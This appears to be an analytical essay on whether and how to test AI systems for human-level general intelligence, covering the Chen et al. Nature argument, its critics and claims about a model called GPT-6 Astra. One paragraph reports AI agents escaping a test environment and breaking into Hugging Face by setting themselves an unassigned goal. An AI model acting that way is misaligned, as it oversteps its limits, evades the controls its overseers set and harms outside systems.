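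The calculation is valid only if the 59 tasks are drawn at random. A developer who chose them could pick the only 59 that its system can do. The result also applies only to the range of tasks on the list. If every task involved written documents, even 5,900 successes would be no evidence that the system could calm a customer on the telephone.

Even within the range, a high pass rate can hide a complete inability to do one kind of task. If 4 per cent of the tasks involve negotiating and the system fails all of those but passes everything else, it would still have a 9 per cent chance of passing all 59 sampled tasks (0.96^59), because the sample might include no negotiations. Examiners who care about negotiation should draw a separate sample of negotiation tasks.

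People may also be unable to pass all 59 tasks. A good employee who succeeded at nine tasks in ten would have about a 1 in 500 chance of doing so (0.9^59). The pass mark should therefore depend on how well people do. If people pass 90 per cent of the tasks, a system that also passes 90 per cent has matched them.

Wages for the human participants would probably be the largest expense of the test. If each of the 59 tasks took six weeks, one human attempt at each would take 354 weeks and cost about $700,000 at $2,000 a week. Several attempts at each would cost a few million dollars, which is a lot for a university department but not for a company that claims to have built AGI.

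### Would most people fail?

One objection to a test drawn from 1,500 jobs is that no human could pass it. Most proofreaders, for example, can't repair an engine. MIRI admits that vocational exams for a long list of jobs would be a bit "unfair" for this reason.

The same problem affects standards that sound more modest, such as scoring above the median on all ten faculties. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on all ten. If the scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the share is one person in 11. A system above the median on everything would have more even abilities than most people do.

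The answer is to separate what a person can already do from what they can learn. Few people can do more than a handful of jobs at once, but a proofreader could take a course in engine repair. MIRI thinks that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. That is hard to verify, and some jobs are surely beyond some people however long they train. But an ordinary adult can learn a great many jobs, including ones that didn't exist when they were at school, and this is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence in humans.

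A fair test would let a system learn a job before being judged on it. The examiners could draw jobs from those that an ordinary adult can learn in six weeks, then give the system and some human newcomers the same training. Most people would pass most of the time, and that would be a suitable standard for the claim that a system can stand in for a person. To support the claim that it can stand in for any person, the test would have to include jobs that take years to learn and compare the system with people who had completed the training.

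A person who learns bookkeeping has less time to learn conference planning, but a developer can copy an untrained system and have each copy learn a different job. Examiners should allow this under the rule that one system must do everything, as long as the copies start out identical and learn for themselves. Their success would show that the original system could learn either job, even if the copy that learned bookkeeping couldn't plan a conference.

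## Has human-level general intelligence already been reached?

Nobody has tested an AI system that thoroughly. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments) and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. They think this is clear without such a test, because people recognise general intelligence in one another without an official test and should judge machines the same way.

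### The case for yes

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but hold that clear cases don't need one. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

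They then reject four requirements that critics often impose, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, because human experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't have to master every task, which no person can do. It can think very differently from us, and it doesn't have to surpass us, which would make it superintelligent.

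Instead of a single test, Chen and colleagues propose tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level: gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries

They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers. Few people ever reach the third, so they don't require it.

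This is a good answer to critics whose standards would also disqualify most people. Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because we already know that those individuals are human.

### Does intelligence require goals?

Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form their own goals, and that even programming agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They argue that this oracle would be intelligent, and therefore that intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

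Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, was shocked by how briefly Chen and colleagues dealt with autonomy. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. If he is right, the oracle could be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues also say that people happen to have both intelligence and autonomy, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner fairly replies that neither remark shows that general intelligence is possible without autonomy.

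The disputed premise is that general intelligence includes setting goals. This is mainly a dispute about what "general intelligence" means, since Conner doesn't challenge their description of what models did in February. The facts have become less clear since then. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that they had done "very creative things" to get there. The agents evidently set themselves an intermediate goal that nobody had given them, but they did so during a task that people had set, so the incident doesn't show that they had goals of their own in Conner's fuller sense.

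Whether or not an oracle counts as generally intelligent, it only responds to questions, so it could not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". It would also be a poor claims handler, because that job includes noticing that a customer hasn't replied for three weeks and phoning her.

### Bodies and slow learners

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, because people would accept that an alien who communicated only by radio was intelligent. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a weak example because he could move normally until about the age of 21, which gave him plenty of time to learn whatever a mind needs to learn from a body.

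Daniel Story, another commenter, noted that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, the definition is already about humans, so it is odd to dismiss a missing human ability as an anthropocentric concern. Whether controlling one's hands counts as a cognitive task is a question about the definition. Conner's version of the objection is partly factual, because he understands the critics to mean that general intelligence needs feedback from an environment, not a particular kind of body. Language models now get some feedback from the programs they run and the games they play, but none from handling wet plaster.

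Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year, and general intelligence is supposed to cover Go as well. The reply assumes that learning speed is separate from intelligence. François Chollet would reject that assumption because he defines intelligence as efficient learning, so more data about models can't settle this disagreement either.

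### Right answers for different reasons

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good performance on particular tasks with intelligence. The title of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, sums up their position. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do the same with new photographs. This doesn't imply that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

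Their other main example compares people with language models, which rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas models tended to give a confident verdict, even if the text they were given warned of the uncertainty. The difference would matter at an insurance company, where a claims handler is supposed to refer uncertain cases to someone else.

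Chen and colleagues reply to complaints about invented facts that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. This answers anyone who thinks an intelligent being can't be wrong. A Daily Nous reader made a better objection, that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her own answers were likely to be weak, while a model's errors were unpredictable. That objection is empirical, and the evidence is changing. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Live Science reports that this hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was therefore much better than Sol at detecting when it lacked the answer, but without results for people on the same questions, nobody can say how far it is from human performance.

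Tim Maudlin, a philosopher at New York University, challenges the comparison with people more directly. Chen and colleagues say that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, without looking inside their heads. Maudlin replies that knowing an answer came from a person is itself evidence of intelligence, because that person has a brain like ours. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is usually enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations.

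Researchers can make up for this by giving a machine more tasks and more unusual ones. But no task could test another of Maudlin's claims. When a reader asked whether any performance would persuade him, he said no, and cited a table of stored replies like Ned Block's. He and Chen and colleagues therefore disagree about what "intelligence" means as well as about the evidence, though only the disagreement about evidence needs to concern an employer.

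### Did the meaning of AGI change?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, rather than success on a fixed set of tests. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition and a later account by Ben Goertzel.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about what those researchers emphasised, but that history doesn't settle the current dispute. Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence in general, and people have used "AGI" in several ways since the 1990s. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the case that human-level general intelligence has been reached look weaker than it is by concentrating on the Turing test, which provides only the lowest tier of evidence.

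Their factual claims matter more. They wrote in early 2026 that language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks, and depended heavily on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. The claim about dependence on people is still largely true, judging by how often people intervene in the work of OpenAI's agents. The claim about long tasks has been outdated since Claude ported Bun to Rust. Their remark that models had solved only isolated mathematical problems, some of them obscure, by rapidly recombining known techniques is also outdated, because the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure.

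Their economic evidence is indirect. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That forecast depends on assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how cheaply, so it isn't independent evidence that AI can't do more. They also mention a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, which could be because the models are inadequate or because the firms haven't learned to use them.

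*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the more limited objection that the available benchmarks don't test every requirement of general intelligence, so higher scores don't show that models meet them all. Chen and colleagues could accept this and still reply that people aren't tested for every requirement either.

### "AGI has arrived"

Fletcher and Khan report that the claim was also made outside academia. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had suggested that some models might already have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude could program about as well as the company's best engineers, though this compares only one skill.

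Brockman's statements about GPT-6 Astra in September were broader but hedged. At a briefing he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview with Stratechery before the announcement, he described AGI as "this blurry thing" and said that either Astra or the model just before or after it would cross most people's threshold. Axios reported that he personally believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term "AGI" in its launch posts, The Next Web (2026) noted.

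Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, which he took to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company. R&D World reports that the company could be a single app that went viral and then "kind of dies away", and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Between the two claims, he treated the term as practically meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra unless he had changed the definition, and his September post didn't give one.

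Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Huang looked forward in his post to bringing 400,000 more into use. That incentive is a reason to ask for a test, though it doesn't make the claim false. The AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a test.

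### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found direct evidence for some, including ARC-AGI-3. For others, including Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, it relied on earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

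Results from earlier models are reasonable evidence about a later one, because new versions usually keep most of the old ones' abilities. But the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that they don't always. Astra might also do badly at Turing's game if OpenAI had trained it more strictly to say that it is an AI.

The AGI Society's warning against crediting Astra with another model's Navier–Stokes proof applies equally to Chen and colleagues' tiers. If each tier of evidence comes from a different system, no single system has met the standard. Johnson mentions GPT-4.5 as the model that passed the Turing test in 2025, but other models won that year's olympiad medals, and GPT-4.5 was far too weak at mathematics to win one. This problem is probably smaller now, because GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than GPT-4.5 and also did well at Turing's game, but a claim about "current language models"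 should still name a specific model.

### What evaluators and critics said about Astra

ARC Prize wasn't alone in declining to call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction, though he didn't name any such task. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to measure Astra against. Her objection would apply equally to the claim that AGI hasn't arrived.

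Diario TI reports that Marcus estimated Astra might meet one or two of the ten conditions in his bet with Miles Brundage, who needs eight to win. This is one bettor's estimate, not a ruling by the judges. The economist Basil Halperin accepted the same list as a standard and told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra is better at operating a computer than its predecessor, so he would need to repeat the experiment with Astra.

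The consultancy Forrester concluded the opposite in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had forecast a first stage of AGI that would work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days, and recognise gaps in its knowledge without reliably filling them. Halperin could agree that Astra does all this. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision sounds more like a capable narrow system than a general one, so Forrester's announcement is little evidence of generality.

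Other researchers doubted the published numbers. Live Science reports that OpenAI gave journalists a draft listing Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, then changed it to 99.9 per cent on the live site. After the launch, OpenAI also changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", repeating a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to find the highest score. The two ARC-AGI-3 figures match ARC Prize's results for different effort settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. That would be consistent with benchmaxxing, but a difference of 1.3 points has no bearing on whether Astra is AGI.

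*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that developers would have to model to produce it. This assumes that developers have to model human intelligence to match it, which is disputed. Deep Blue's engineers didn't model Kasparov's brain, and evolution produced brains without modelling anything. The essay's point that recent audits have undermined the evidence from benchmarks is more convincing, but flaws in the benchmarks don't prove that AI systems lack general intelligence.

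### Is AGI a milestone?

Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and some researchers with no commercial interest in it agree that people should stop asking whether it has arrived. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a set of interrelated abilities. Whether it has been reached would then be true in one sense and false in another. The essay also objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of robots such as C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

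Yann LeCun objects to the word "general", because he regards human intelligence as highly specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and LeCun defended himself with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and the number of ways to sort those patterns into two groups is

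2^(2^1,000,000)

A brain that stores about 3 × 10^15 bits in its connections could represent at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of the possible ways of sorting its inputs, a vanishingly small share, so no brain is universal. But nearly all of the possible ways are random and nobody would want to learn them, so people may still be general in the ordinary sense of being able to learn most things that matter to them. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

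Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran called this the important step in their argument and doubted that Turing would have taken it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more practical reason to drop the question in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable to anyone present and whose effects followed directly from the device itself. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on work, wealth and safety, but a definition has to describe the system itself. The effects also depend on how companies reorganise, what the law permits and how quickly people adapt, which can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing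 to act on, and that people could meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI to blend so smoothly into existing economic growth that nobody will find a turning point even in hindsight, according to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

Their argument depends on the factual premise that useful AI spreads slowly. New technologies usually have spread slowly, but the virtual human claim describes an exception. A drop-in remote worker would use the same email, files and software as the person it replaced, so a company would have much less to reorganise. If such a system existed, its effects could come soon after it had the necessary abilities.

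Halperin thinks that financial markets would show whether investors expected this. In a standard economic model,

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

where g is expected growth in consumption, ρ is how much people prefer to have things now, and θ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. With Halperin's rule of thumb that θ is about 1, and with ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. But Roytburg reports that Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model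 releases. Investors can be wrong, of course, and a system as general as a person might have little effect on growth if it cost more to run than a salary.

### Who still needs a threshold?

Contracts, forecasts and laws that refer to AGI need a definite answer about whether it has been reached. If a company's rights end when AGI arrives, somebody has to decide whether it has, and so does whoever settles a Metaculus forecast about it. This is a good reason to think definitions matter, but it doesn't show that the threshold has to be AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI eventually gave Microsoft's rights an end date that didn't depend on AGI, which is much easier to enforce than a verdict on intelligence.

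Governments have also found substitutes for deciding whether a system is AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This measure is crude because a better algorithm can achieve the same ability with less computing, but a regulator can check it without a theory of the mind. Thresholds for particular abilities address people's worries more directly. OpenAI could rate GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and apply the safeguards that come with the rating, without deciding whether it was AGI. An insurance company could similarly specify in its contract with an AI supplier how many claims the system must settle without help, and how many of those decisions customers may overturn on appeal.
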